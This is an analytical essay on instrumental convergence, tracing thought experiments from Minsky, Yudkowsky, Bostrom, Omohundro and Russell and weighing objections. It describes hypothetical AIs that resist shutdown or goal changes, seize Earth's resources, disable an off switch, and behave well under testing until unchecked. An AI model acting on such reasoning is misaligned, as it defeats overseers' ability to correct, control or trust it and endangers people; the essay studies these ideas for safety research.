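# Early intuitions and popular illustrations of instrumental convergence, from Minsky to Russell

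## What instrumental convergence claims

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps the agent reach a final goal. The claim comes up mostly in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), where it underlies the worry that a capable enough machine could have reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown whatever purpose its designers gave it, even one that sounds harmless.

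Most people meet the idea through a few short illustrations. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that takes over the Earth's resources to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a statement in number theory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that a machine might put the atoms in human bodies to other uses. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), described a robot that is sent to fetch coffee and disables its own off switch. All four rest on much the same reasoning, which is easier to judge in separate steps.

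### Final and instrumental goals

Money is the familiar example. One person wants to open a school, another wants to sail round the world, and a third wants to write an opera that nobody will pay for. Their goals have little in common, but each has reason to earn and save, because money can buy teachers, a boat or time to write. Someone who knew nothing about their goals could still predict that all three would want money. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives a more mundane example that is probably better. Few people care about tax returns, but most have reason to file one, because failing to file causes trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they want.

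Money is an imperfect model for machines, though. As Bostrom points out, people also pursue wealth for status, friends and comfort, and they usually value their own survival for itself. The claim about machines can't rely on such motives. A purely instrumental goal lasts only as long as it serves the final goal. If money could no longer buy boats, the would-be sailor would lose the reason to save, and a machine would likewise lose its reason to stay switched on once staying on no longer served its final goal.

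### Bostrom's thesis and its five goals

Bostrom gave instrumental convergence its standard statement in May 2012. He wanted a way to predict what a superintelligent machine, one far beyond human ability, would do. An observer might base predictions on the goal the designers intended, or on knowing that they had copied the machine from a human brain. Bostrom thought some prediction was possible even without this knowledge, because some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He inferred that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those instrumental goals.

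The thesis combines a claim about what is useful with a claim about what agents would do. Intelligence connects the two, because a smarter agent is more likely to recognize what would help. The formal statement is hedged with "many" and "a wide range", but just before it Bostrom uses the much stronger phrases "almost any intelligent agent" and "almost any final goal". He paired the thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which claims that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

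Bostrom lists five instrumental goals, most of them with limits attached:

- Self-preservation. If a goal lies partly in the future, an agent that is still around can do more to bring it about. The agent need not value survival as such, and software that can copy itself might care little about any one copy.
- Goal preservation, which Bostrom calls "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to serve its present final goal later if it still has that goal later, so it has reason to resist changes to it. This doesn't apply to subgoals, which any sensible agent revises as it learns. There are exceptions even for final goals. An agent might rewrite its own goal so that partners can trust it to keep a bargain.
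- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning makes for better decisions. But thinking costs something, and an agent with reliable advisers may need less of it. Bostrom cites the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good and then digests part of its brain.
- Better technology. An agent with more efficient methods gets more of what it values from the same inputs, minus the cost of developing those methods and learning to use them.
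- Resource acquisition. With mature technology, matter, energy, space and time could serve almost any project. An agent that lacks the technology, or that finds rivals already in possession, may have little reason to bother.

The list is meant to predict that an agent would pursue these things, but not how it would do so. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to find ways that would not readily occur to people.

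### Earlier versions

Little of this was new in 2012. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous machines, includes a 1970 passage by the statistician I. J. Good. Good doubted that people could control an "ultraintelligent" machine by standing ready to cut its power. The machine could recommend its own operators, make sure they were well paid, and later replace them with robots so that nobody would switch it off. Muehlhauser also lists Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, in which a program that spreads from computer to computer starts to seek survival and resources as subgoals. However, both Good's passage and Ryan's plot are about particular machines, not goals in general.

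Yudkowsky (2001) made that general claim in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, under the heading "Convergent Subgoals", eleven years before Bostrom's paper. He argued that a typical goal-directed system has reason to favor a future that contains some effective agent with the same goal. Its own survival is the simplest way to arrange that, but a machine with the same goal newly arrived from a distant star would do just as well. He also noted exceptions. A machine that has met its goal has no further reason to exist if no later event can undo the result, and a machine whose final goal is to end itself never had such a reason. Yudkowsky did not think convergence was fatal to building benevolent AI, and wrote that a subgoal being common among goal systems in general "doesn't lend the subgoal magical powers in any specific goal system".

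Bostrom had argued for goal preservation in a 2003 paper, partly as reassurance. If an agent's top goal is X, and it expects that switching to Y would make X less likely, it will not choose to switch. A superintelligence that started out friendly could therefore be relied on not to give up its friendliness. The same reasoning applies equally to bad goals, and the paperclip machine in that paper resists any attempt to change its goal.

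### Omohundro's chess robot

Bostrom credits the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with the pioneering papers on the subject. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, named four "natural drives", including efficiency and self-preservation. The better-known version is Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which opens with a chess-playing robot, chosen because hardly anyone would think it dangerous. In a March 2008 talk on the paper, later published as a transcript, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, said that unless its designers took great care, such a robot would act like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", resisting anyone who tried to unplug it, breaking into other machines and copying itself, and trying to steal resources.

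He begins by defining an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it runs on neural networks or a theorem prover. Such a system would have reason to improve its own software, since a better algorithm would improve its play in every later game. But a careless change might alter the goal along with the algorithm, so the system would first need to make the goal explicit.

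Omohundro then borrows from economics the idea of a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. An agent that behaves otherwise can lose resources for nothing. Omohundro's example is a traveler who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and therefore drives in circles without ending up better off. A self-improving machine would look for such flaws in itself and remove them, if that didn't take too many resources.

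A robot whose utility function counts games of chess would give a very low score to any action that lets someone unplug it, because it can't play without power. It would also guard its goal, because it would play fewer games if it had a different one. More space, time, matter and energy would help it play, and its utility function doesn't include harm to whoever had them before. Omohundro acknowledged that a lot depends on the exact goal. If the designers told the robot to maximize the number in its internal register of wins, it could increase that number directly without playing chess.

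Bostrom is less convinced by the step about rationality. An agent that never meets anyone trying to exploit it, or that refuses bets as a policy, loses little by holding somewhat inconsistent beliefs, and it saves the effort of making them consistent. That counts against the idea that every advanced system would turn itself into a perfect maximizer of expected utility. It is a much weaker objection to the chess robot argument, which only requires the robot to prefer more chess to less.

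Bostrom also disliked the word "drive". Omohundro used it to mean a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", but the word suggests an urge that the agent feels and might resist. People can pursue a goal without such an urge, as they do when they file a tax return.

### Five premises

The chess robot and the other illustrations share a line of reasoning that comes down to five premises:

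1. The machine chooses whatever best serves a fixed final goal of which it is certain.
2. Some means, such as more resources or staying switched on, raises its chance of success.
3. Nothing in the goal or the situation makes that means cost more than it adds.
4. The machine can see this and act on it.
5. The same holds for most other final goals.

Some of these premises are easy to leave out. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) compressed each drive into a conditional. The one for resources is roughly that if a robot aims to play chess well, and extra resources would improve its play, it should try to acquire them. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this. The conditional covers premises 1 and 2 but assumes premise 3 (no offsetting cost). It also concludes with what the robot *should* do given its goal, and premise 4 is needed to predict what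 it would do.

Premise 3 is the one that usually fails for people. A woman who wants to open a school could rob a bank to raise the money, but she doesn't, because she cares about other things too and the police would probably catch her. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, gives a version of the argument in which a chess robot's utility function rewards winning as many games as possible. The robot has no other concerns to hold it back, so any restraint would have to come from its situation. Even a modest goal doesn't guarantee restraint. Bostrom considers a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips, and observes that it might keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, so long as no other action had a higher expected utility. The extra certainty would be tiny, but premise 3 requires only that it outweigh what the machine gives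 up to get it.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, objects to Premise 4 on the grounds that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside its search space, the set of positions and moves it can examine. This is true of ordinary chess engines. They compare moves, and stopping someone from pulling the plug isn't a move. Omohundro's robot is different because it is assumed to plan in the physical world. But he invited the objection by telling his audience that the argument covered all the systems discussed at the conference, once they became powerful enough.

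An illustration can show premises 1 to 4 holding together in one imagined case, because its author can stipulate all of them. The thesis also needs premise 5, which a single case can't establish. Readers tend to fill this gap by replacing chess with another goal, such as Bostrom's examples of calculating digits of pi or counting the grains of sand on an island, and finding that the argument still seems to work. This is some evidence for premise 5, since the reasoning didn't depend on chess in particular. But a machine can always produce more digits of pi, just as it can always play more games of chess. Yudkowsky noticed in 2001 that self-preservation is convergent only among goals that need constant tending, or that an agent can fulfill more completely by tending them.

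What "most" means also depends on which goals one counts. Omohundro conceded that the drives do not apply to "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off, but he set these aside as irrelevant to most real systems. He may well be right, but that is a claim about what engineers will build, which thought experiments can't settle.

The table dates each illustration by the text in which its author set it out. Omohundro posted his paper in November 2007 and published it in February 2008. A draft of Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, is dated 31 August 2006. Minsky's suggestion is known from a textbook that gives no date for it.

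| Year | Author | Final goal | Means the machine turns to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, in print by 2010 | Minsky | Settle the Riemann hypothesis | Takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky | Settle the Riemann hypothesis | Turns the solar system into computronium, matter rearranged to compute as efficiently as possible |
| 2003 | Bostrom | Make as many paperclips as possible | Turns the Earth and then parts of space into factories; resists changes to its goal |
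| 2008 | Omohundro | Play chess | Resists shutdown, copies itself, takes resources, guards its goal |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky | Unspecified | Uses the atoms in human bodies |
| 2016 | Russell, in Scientific American | Fetch coffee | Disables its off switch; may kill anyone who might interfere |

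## Taking resources: Minsky's Riemann hypothesis machine and Yudkowsky's atoms

The Riemann hypothesis amounts to the claim that the number of primes up to any n differs from a standard estimate by at most a fixed multiple of √n × ln n, as *The Riemann Hypothesis Part 1* (2019) explains. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859, and it remained open until November 2026. It was a good choice for illustrating a harmless-sounding goal because it was extremely hard and the answer itself could hurt nobody.

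### What Minsky said

The main source for Minsky's example is one sentence in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. According to the textbook, Minsky "once suggested" that a program for solving the Riemann hypothesis might seize all of Earth's resources to build bigger supercomputers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute reproduces the passage in its post *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013).

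Wikipedia cites the 2003 edition for this sentence, probably by mistake. The sentence follows one about Omohundro's 2008 paper and begins with "Similarly", so it can't have appeared in this form in 2003. A forum post, *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, places the passage in the third edition, released in 2009.

Russell and Norvig conclude from Minsky's example that a program needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself, even if its users only want it to play chess or prove theorems. They file the example under the risk that learning will lead a system into unintended behavior. But the machine's goal is still the original one, a proof, when it takes the Earth, so learning matters only because it could make the machine capable enough to carry out the plan. The example fits better under another risk they discuss on the same pages, the difficulty of specifying what a machine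 should maximize. They illustrate that risk with a machine that is given the task of minimizing human suffering and ends the human race.

The textbook passage gives no source for Minsky's suggestion, so the attribution is second-hand. LessWrong's wiki entry on the scenario, *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, describes it as only "possibly" his.

There is better evidence that Minsky held the general idea. Muehlhauser's *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s* quotes a 2015 recollection by Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, of a conversation around 1990, when Minsky chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky remarked that an infant learns language as a subgoal of getting a drink of water, and that a machine trying to play perfect chess might similarly have the subgoal of turning the universe's resources into computers. Drexler heard the remark himself, but he was writing about 25 years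 later, so the wording may not be exact.

The infant example is useful because it shows that a means can be much bigger than the end it serves: learning a language is a far larger undertaking than getting a drink. Perfect chess shows more clearly than a proof why more computing would help. The rules fix every legal game in advance, and a machine that could search all of them would play perfectly. A proof might instead depend on one idea that no amount of extra hardware would provide.

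Minsky (1984), in the *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, first written in 1983, warned that people who let a servant choose the means may find out too late that the servant misread their wishes, as in the stories of Faust and the Sorcerer's Apprentice. He added that people often don't know what they want. He thought the worst risk would come from goal-seeking programs that make themselves more powerful, because a slight accident of design could lead them "to place their goals ahead of ours". He came close to instrumental convergence when he wrote that the danger grows with the range of methods people leave open. But he didn't argue that machines with different goals would settle on the same methods, and he didn't mention taking resources.

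### From design error to final goal

Yudkowsky enlarged the scenario in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), in which people ask an AI for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and it converts the whole solar system into computronium, killing everyone. He called this a "subgoal stomp", a design failure in which a subgoal overrides the goal it should serve.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) gave much the same diagnosis without naming Minsky or the Riemann hypothesis. In his example, a superintelligence given a mathematical problem turns the solar system into one huge computer, killing the person who posed the problem. Bostrom blamed programmers who mistakenly promote a subgoal to a "supergoal", or final goal.

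On this diagnosis, the machine is defective. People want a proof for some further reason, such as curiosity, and a machine that took this reason into account would recognize that killing them makes the proof useless to them. In 2001, Yudkowsky was fairly optimistic that a well-designed AI would take it into account. He wrote that such an AI would seek effectiveness but would never seek, or be tempted to seek, "context-destructive power", meaning power that comes at the expense of the aim it is supposed to serve.

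Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes the Riemann hypothesis the machine's final goal. The machine is working correctly here, and it has no higher goal to lose sight of. This is the version that illustrates instrumental convergence, and I think most readers would find it harder to fix, because better reasoning about subgoals would only make the machine more effective.

### How much computing is enough

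All these versions assume that the machine never has enough computing power. A simple example shows when this would be true. Suppose c units of computing give the machine a 1 − 2^(−c) chance of finding a proof, and it values a proof at 1 and everything else at 0. One unit gives it a 50% chance, two give 75%, and ten give 99.9%. An eleventh adds only about 0.05 percentage points, but it still helps, as does every unit after that. If using more computing has no downside for the machine, it has no reason to stop at any number of units.

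Now suppose that taking each unit also subtracts 0.01 on the same scale. The sixth unit adds 0.0156 and is worth taking, but the seventh adds only 0.0078, so the machine stops after six, with a 98.4% chance of a proof. The third of the five premises, that nothing makes the means take away more than it adds, holds for six units and then fails. Even if each unit subtracts only 0.000001, the machine stops after nineteen.

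How much the machine takes depends on how quickly the returns fall. If the chance of a proof were c/(c + 1), one unit would still give 50%, but ten would give only 91%. The machine would then take nine units at the higher price and 999 at the lower one. Nobody knows which curve a hard mathematical problem follows, if it follows a smooth curve at all.

A downside to taking more resources also restrains the machine only if it affects the machine's goal. Taking a hospital's electricity doesn't make a proof less likely, but the risk of getting caught does. If each unit carried a separate 1% risk that people would shut the machine down before it finished, it would again do best to stop at six. However, a more capable machine would presumably run a lower risk, so this restraint weakens as the machine becomes more dangerous.

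Proving the Riemann hypothesis is a finite goal, unlike making as many paperclips as possible, but Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a machine could still have reason to keep working after it finds a proof. A sensible reasoner never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded, because the proof might contain an error and the program that checked it might contain a bug. He makes much the same argument about a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips.

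This shows that a goal isn't safe merely because it is finite. But the machine would go as far as converting the solar system only if further checking carried almost no penalty. In the example, the remaining doubt halves with each unit, so even a tiny penalty soon outweighs the benefit of reducing it further. Telling the machine to stop at 99% would help less than it seems to. Seven units would be enough, but a plan that converts the solar system also clears 99%, and the target alone gives no reason to prefer the smaller plan.

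### What the atoms line adds

In Minsky's example, the machine takes things that people need. In his 2008 chapter in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky wrote that a machine could also use people themselves as material. It would feel neither hatred nor love for them, but they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else." He was describing what an AI would do if it already had molecular nanotechnology, or something equally fast, and could rearrange matter throughout the solar system.

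The main point of Yudkowsky's remark about atoms is that a machine could harm people without malice, just as builders can drain a pond without having anything against the frogs. But people's atoms would be a weak motive, because all human bodies together make up less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, and a machine that was short of matter would have better places to look. It would have stronger reasons to harm people because they occupy land, use energy, and might interfere by switching it off or building a second machine with a different goal.

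Yudkowsky later put the point more exactly, in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted and answered in 2016. To a paperclip maximizer, leaving a person alive "represents an opportunity cost", the value of whatever else the maximizer could have done with the same resources. Those resources include land and sunlight as well as atoms.

### Would a machine spare people?

Caplan replied to that passage with one word, "Agree," but he disagreed about what followed from it. He saw no reason to expect machines to gain capability very rapidly, and wrote that he would be grateful if self-driving cars arrived before his younger son was old enough to drive, which was ten years away. He also thought that AIs not being "automatically nice" was a flimsy reason for worry, since no group or species is. He found it plausible that some AIs would be dangerous, but only because governments would make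 them so on purpose, and he found this no scarier than the dangerous governments that already exist.

These answers don't fit together well. A commenter under the post pointed out that if a paperclip maximizer would kill people for their atoms, a designer could produce a dangerous machine without meaning to. Caplan would have to hold either that such machines will stay weak or that nobody will build one by accident, and Yudkowsky asked him in the comments which he meant. Yudkowsky also said that nobody had good knowledge about timing. He recalled that Enrico Fermi had said net energy from nuclear power was fifty years away, only two years before overseeing the first working reactor.

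Others reject the point that Caplan granted. Another commenter quoted Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, who expected very smart AIs to be interested mostly in each other, and observed that people haven't exterminated the ants. The commenter added that a superintelligence might move into space, which would suit its projects better. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, argue instead that a superintelligence with alien goals would have little use for people as workers, trading partners or pets, and would not leave them alone either.

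A machine that moved into space could still mine the Earth as well as the asteroids, provided that the Earth yielded more resources than mining it used. If the machine collected most of the Sun's energy, the Earth would freeze even if the machine never touched anyone. And unlike ants, people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival to it.

Economists' long-standing argument that two parties can both gain from trade, even if one is better at everything, assumes that each party keeps what it owns. A machine that could take people's land and energy would compare what they offered with what it could produce from the same resources without them. The number of horses fell sharply after engines began doing their work more cheaply, and many of the horses alive today are kept because people like them.

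That suggests a better hope, that a machine might care about people a little. Sparing them would mean giving up very little energy, since the Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky's point about opportunity cost still applies, because a machine that cared nothing for people would have no reason to give up even a billionth. But as with the eleventh unit of computing, a very small reason not to take it would reverse the decision.

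So the dispute is about whether and how the machine would care about people. Pessimists think that a faint but lasting concern for people is almost as hard to build as a full one. A machine might also care about people in some distorted way that didn't include letting them live as they wished. The atoms line can't settle this, because its premise is an AI that doesn't love anyone.

### The proof of November 2026

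On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude (Associated Press, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers, and links the result to Bostrom's computronium scenario. No one has reported that Claude seized any computers while working on the proof.

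This case is a weaker test of Minsky's example than it looks. Minsky's machine has the proof as its fixed final goal, whereas Claude received it as a task, and nobody has shown that Claude valued the proof for its own sake, let alone above everything else. Alpöge also guided the work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account, in which he had the two of them try to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and steered the work to the right analogue of that setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish. Because a person chose the direction and a company supplied the computers, Claude had less to gain from taking more resources and a real chance of getting caught. The case therefore does little to test premise 1 (a fixed final goal) or premise 3 (no offsetting cost), and a single goal can't test premise 5 (most other goals).

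The proof does count against the scenario's assumption that the problem might be hard enough to need a planet's worth of computing. Existing computers were enough, and Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the proof runs only from October 6 to November 16, 2026.

Yudkowsky took the proof as a warning, calling the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which is not weapons-grade but comes from a process that could enrich it further. He was worried because he expected the same methods to work on anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI, not because Claude had behaved like Minsky's machine. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035.

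Some people answered that the problem must have been easier than expected. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Soares's reply that, in that case, radically more efficient AI algorithms might also be easier to find than expected. Williams considers both Yudkowsky's reading and the opposite one, in which this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and a model that can prove the hardest theorems still struggles to plan a wedding.

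Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees with Yudkowsky that progress will be fast, but finds Claude's conduct reassuring. Claude could have said the problem was beyond it, and Snider doubts Alpöge would have noticed. Instead it kept working, and Snider thinks people can now leave it unsupervised for weeks and might use the same persistence in safety research. A commenter replied that making AI reliably safe may be far harder than proving the Riemann hypothesis, in which case the proof shows more progress in dangerous capabilities than in safety.

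Snider's evidence is weaker than he suggests. Alpöge describes a close collaboration, at least early on, and a lack of news about misbehavior doesn't show what the model did. Still, Claude worked on the very problem in Minsky's example and, as far as anyone has reported, did not try to take resources. This is some evidence that a capable model can work on a hard task without treating it as a final goal to pursue by any means.

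## The paperclip maximizer: an arbitrary goal

People want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody would defend the paperclip maximizer's final goal. Bostrom introduced the example in his 2003 paper to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence might have serving humanity as its highest goal and no wish to revolt, or its only goal might be "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible".

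The paperclip example appears again later in the paper, among the risks. A well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing a machine's goal system, so the machine's top goal becomes making paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

The scenario contained two of the five instrumental goals that Bostrom listed nine years later: goal preservation, because the machine resists any change to its goal, and resource acquisition. The factories are only a means of making paperclips, a detail that retellings often omit. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), for example, the machine turns the whole universe into paperclips.

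The 2003 paper gives an argument only for goal preservation. It presents the factories as a consequence without explaining why they follow. It does suggest that nobody would stop them, because the first superintelligence might have no rivals and be able to block any interference. Bostrom still recommended building one as soon as possible, with great care, because he thought it could protect people from other dangers, such as advanced nanotechnology.

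### Who thought of it first

On March 11, 2003, Yudkowsky sent a message to the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. He worried about hostile AIs with no appealing qualities, only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom presented his paper later that year, at a conference in Baden-Baden held from July 28 to August 2.

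Yudkowsky's mention is therefore the earliest known public one, by more than four months. But conference papers are usually finished well before the conference, so Bostrom may have written about the idea first. They could also have discussed it privately. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, reports that both men were on the Extropians list and often corresponded. Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky on other matters but doesn't credit anyone for the paperclip example.

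Yudkowsky believes he had the idea earlier still. In a podcast with the writer Sam Harris, transcribed in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), he said that as far as he knew it was his, but added, "It could still be Bostrom." In 2023 he offered $200 for an older message he remembered writing, but no such message has surfaced publicly. An older LessWrong wiki entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, credits Bostrom; a later revision credited conversations between the two men, and the current text credits Yudkowsky.

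### Two different mistakes

The missing message matters because Yudkowsky thinks people have misunderstood the example. In the version he remembers, an AI that nobody asked to make paperclips ends up with "a randomly rolled utility function" that happens to be best satisfied by a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip.

The shapes are tiny because small ones use less material. An ordinary paperclip weighs about a gram. If a thousand iron atoms in the right arrangement also counted as a paperclip, the same gram would make about ten billion billion of them. A machine maximizing only the number of paperclips would have no reason to make them large enough to hold paper.

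Popular retellings usually put the AI in charge of a paperclip factory. Ough, for example, describes an AI "tasked with improving the output of a paperclip factory". Yudkowsky objects that the first general AI will come from a research lab, and that its builders won't be foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips. He worries instead about how hard it is to give a machine any particular goal and make sure the goal doesn't change.

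AI researchers call the first kind of mistake, giving the machine the wrong goal, a failure of outer alignment. A failure of inner alignment occurs when they specify a suitable goal but training produces a machine that pursues a different one. LessWrong renamed its paperclip maximizer page *Squiggle maximizer (formerly paperclip maximizer)* to emphasize inner alignment failures. Better instructions could prevent an outer alignment failure but might not help with an inner one.

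The 2003 texts don't clearly separate the two kinds of failure. Yudkowsky's March message doesn't mention molecules or explain how the AI got its goal, so the evidence for what he originally meant is his own later account. Bostrom blames a mistake in designing the goal system, which could cover either kind of failure, and his paper doesn't mention a paperclip factory owner or anyone asking a machine to run a factory.

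### The game and the corporation

Frank Lantz's browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017) made the factory version famous. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, a review of the game, describes how the player starts by clicking a button to make paperclips and spends the proceeds on automation. Playing the stock market soon brings in money much faster than selling paperclips. Later the player uses "HypnoDrones" to bring the world under the AI's control, and sends out self-copying probes. Players thus work out some instrumental goals for themselves, since money and influence are useful only for making more paperclips.

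The review calls Bostrom's thought experiment "a horror story about accumulation" and complains that he says little about the economic system behind the race to build AI. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related argument in a 2017 BuzzFeed News essay, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He started from Elon Musk's version of the scenario, in which an AI told to pick strawberries covers the world with strawberry fields. Chiang thought technology executives who feared such a machine were describing their own companies, which pursue growth without asking whether it is a good idea.

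The comparison is useful up to a point. A company can do great harm in pursuit of profit without hating anyone, and much of the restraint on it comes from laws and competitors. But its employees also have consciences and can refuse or quit, while the paperclip machine has no part with a different goal. Even if Chiang is right about why executives find the scenario plausible, his explanation doesn't show whether it is.

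### Why the scenario needs two theses

The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence does not guarantee worthwhile goals, although a common first reaction is that anything clever enough to take over the Earth would find something better to do with it than make paperclips. In the Harris conversation, Yudkowsky defended the thesis by imagining a powerful being that offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. People would pursue the reward intelligently, continuing to grow food and looking for better manufacturing methods, without needing to care about paperclips for their own sake. Yudkowsky argues that a mind that did care about paperclips for their own sake could plan just as well.

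This is a good argument that such a mind is possible, but it doesn't show that anyone is likely to build one. Yudkowsky also accepts that some minds, including human ones, change their goals as they become smarter. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) mentions another reason for doubt, which is that a machine trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want.

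Even if a machine's goal were to make paperclips, orthogonality wouldn't explain why it should take the Earth, since it might run one factory and leave everyone alone. Instrumental convergence supplies the missing step. Suppose a machine has one factory and ten years, and each year a factory can either make one batch of paperclips or build another factory. If the machine only makes paperclips, it gets ten batches. If it spends the first eight years building, it has 256 factories, which make 512 batches in the last two years, the most any plan can produce.

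So the best plan produces no paperclips for eight years. A machine with the goal of making staples could follow the same plan if its factories could make either product, and an observer couldn't tell the two machines apart until the ninth year. The example assumes that both machines have room to grow and expect to be left running. A paperclip machine that expected to lose its factory after one year would start making paperclips immediately.

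The paperclip scenario depends on both the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. If high intelligence always brought good values, a superintelligence might still gather resources, but it would use them well. If different goals didn't lead to the same means, a machine with a worthless goal might waste only the resources of its own factory.

### Would such a clever machine misunderstand?

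The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), argues that the scenario is incoherent because it requires an AI brilliant enough to work out how to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet so stupid that it causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He also doubts that engineers able to build such a machine would give it control of the world without testing it.

Keith Henson raised a similar doubt on another mailing list in February 2004. He suggested that a paperclip machine might think about what paperclips are for, switch to report covers as a better way to do the job, and eventually give up on paper and make magnetic media. Yudkowsky (2004) replied in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" The goal of Yudkowsky's machine is paperclips themselves, not keeping papers together as in Henson's version, so learning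 why people use paperclips gives it no reason to pursue anything else.

The machine may understand perfectly well what its makers meant and still not act on it. This answers Pinker's objection if the machine already has paperclips as its final goal, but it doesn't explain how the machine got that goal. Present-day language models usually understand that a request for more paperclips isn't a request to dismantle the Earth. If developers could give a machine the final goal of doing what people mean, greater intelligence would help it avoid the mistake. That makes the factory version less plausible. It weakens Yudkowsky's version much less, because the machine's goal there never came from an instruction it could misunderstand.

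Testing might also fail to reveal the machine's goal. A machine that wanted paperclips, and knew that its makers would change its goal if they found out, would have reason to behave well until they stopped checking. Tests could still catch a machine too weak to realize this or too clumsy to hide its goal, so Pinker's point is stronger if developers encounter the problem in weak machines first.

### Does one goal speak for most?

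Wanting as many paperclips as possible is a special kind of goal, even though paperclips have no special connection with power. This makes the example a less fair test of premise 5, that the same holds for most other goals, than it seems. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky makes the machine's utility proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by how long each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. The trillionth paperclip is then worth as much as the first, and one that lasts a million years is worth a million that last a year each. The machine therefore always has a reason to make more paperclips and to protect the ones it has.

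A machine with a different goal can behave differently. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that paperclip production would stop by itself, because the machine would gain less and less from making more paperclips while everyone else would gain more and more from stopping it. Eventually, a market mechanism that weighs everyone's interests would favor stopping. However, under Yudkowsky's definition, the machine's gain from each paperclip doesn't fall, and a machine powerful enough to take the Earth could ignore the market.

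Gallow gives a better counterexample, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would only delay the delivery. Gallow also separates Bostrom's claim about what would be useful to have from his claim about what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail.

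Gallow assumes that the machine is rational and that its desires are random, in order to see what can be said about goals in general. Each way the world could turn out gets a random score, independent of the others. In a single decision with no later choices, the machine is equally likely to prefer either of two acts with different expected consequences. For every set of desires that favors owning a factory, another favors not owning one.

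That result is a weak test of instrumental convergence, which mostly concerns getting into a better position for later choices. When Gallow includes later choices, he does find that the machine would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and keep more choices open. For instance, suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a free choice among three others. If the machine's liking for each outcome is random, its favorite is equally likely to be any of the four, so it takes the second door three times out of four.

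Gallow finds no general tendency toward survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resource acquisition. He concludes that his results give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building superintelligence.

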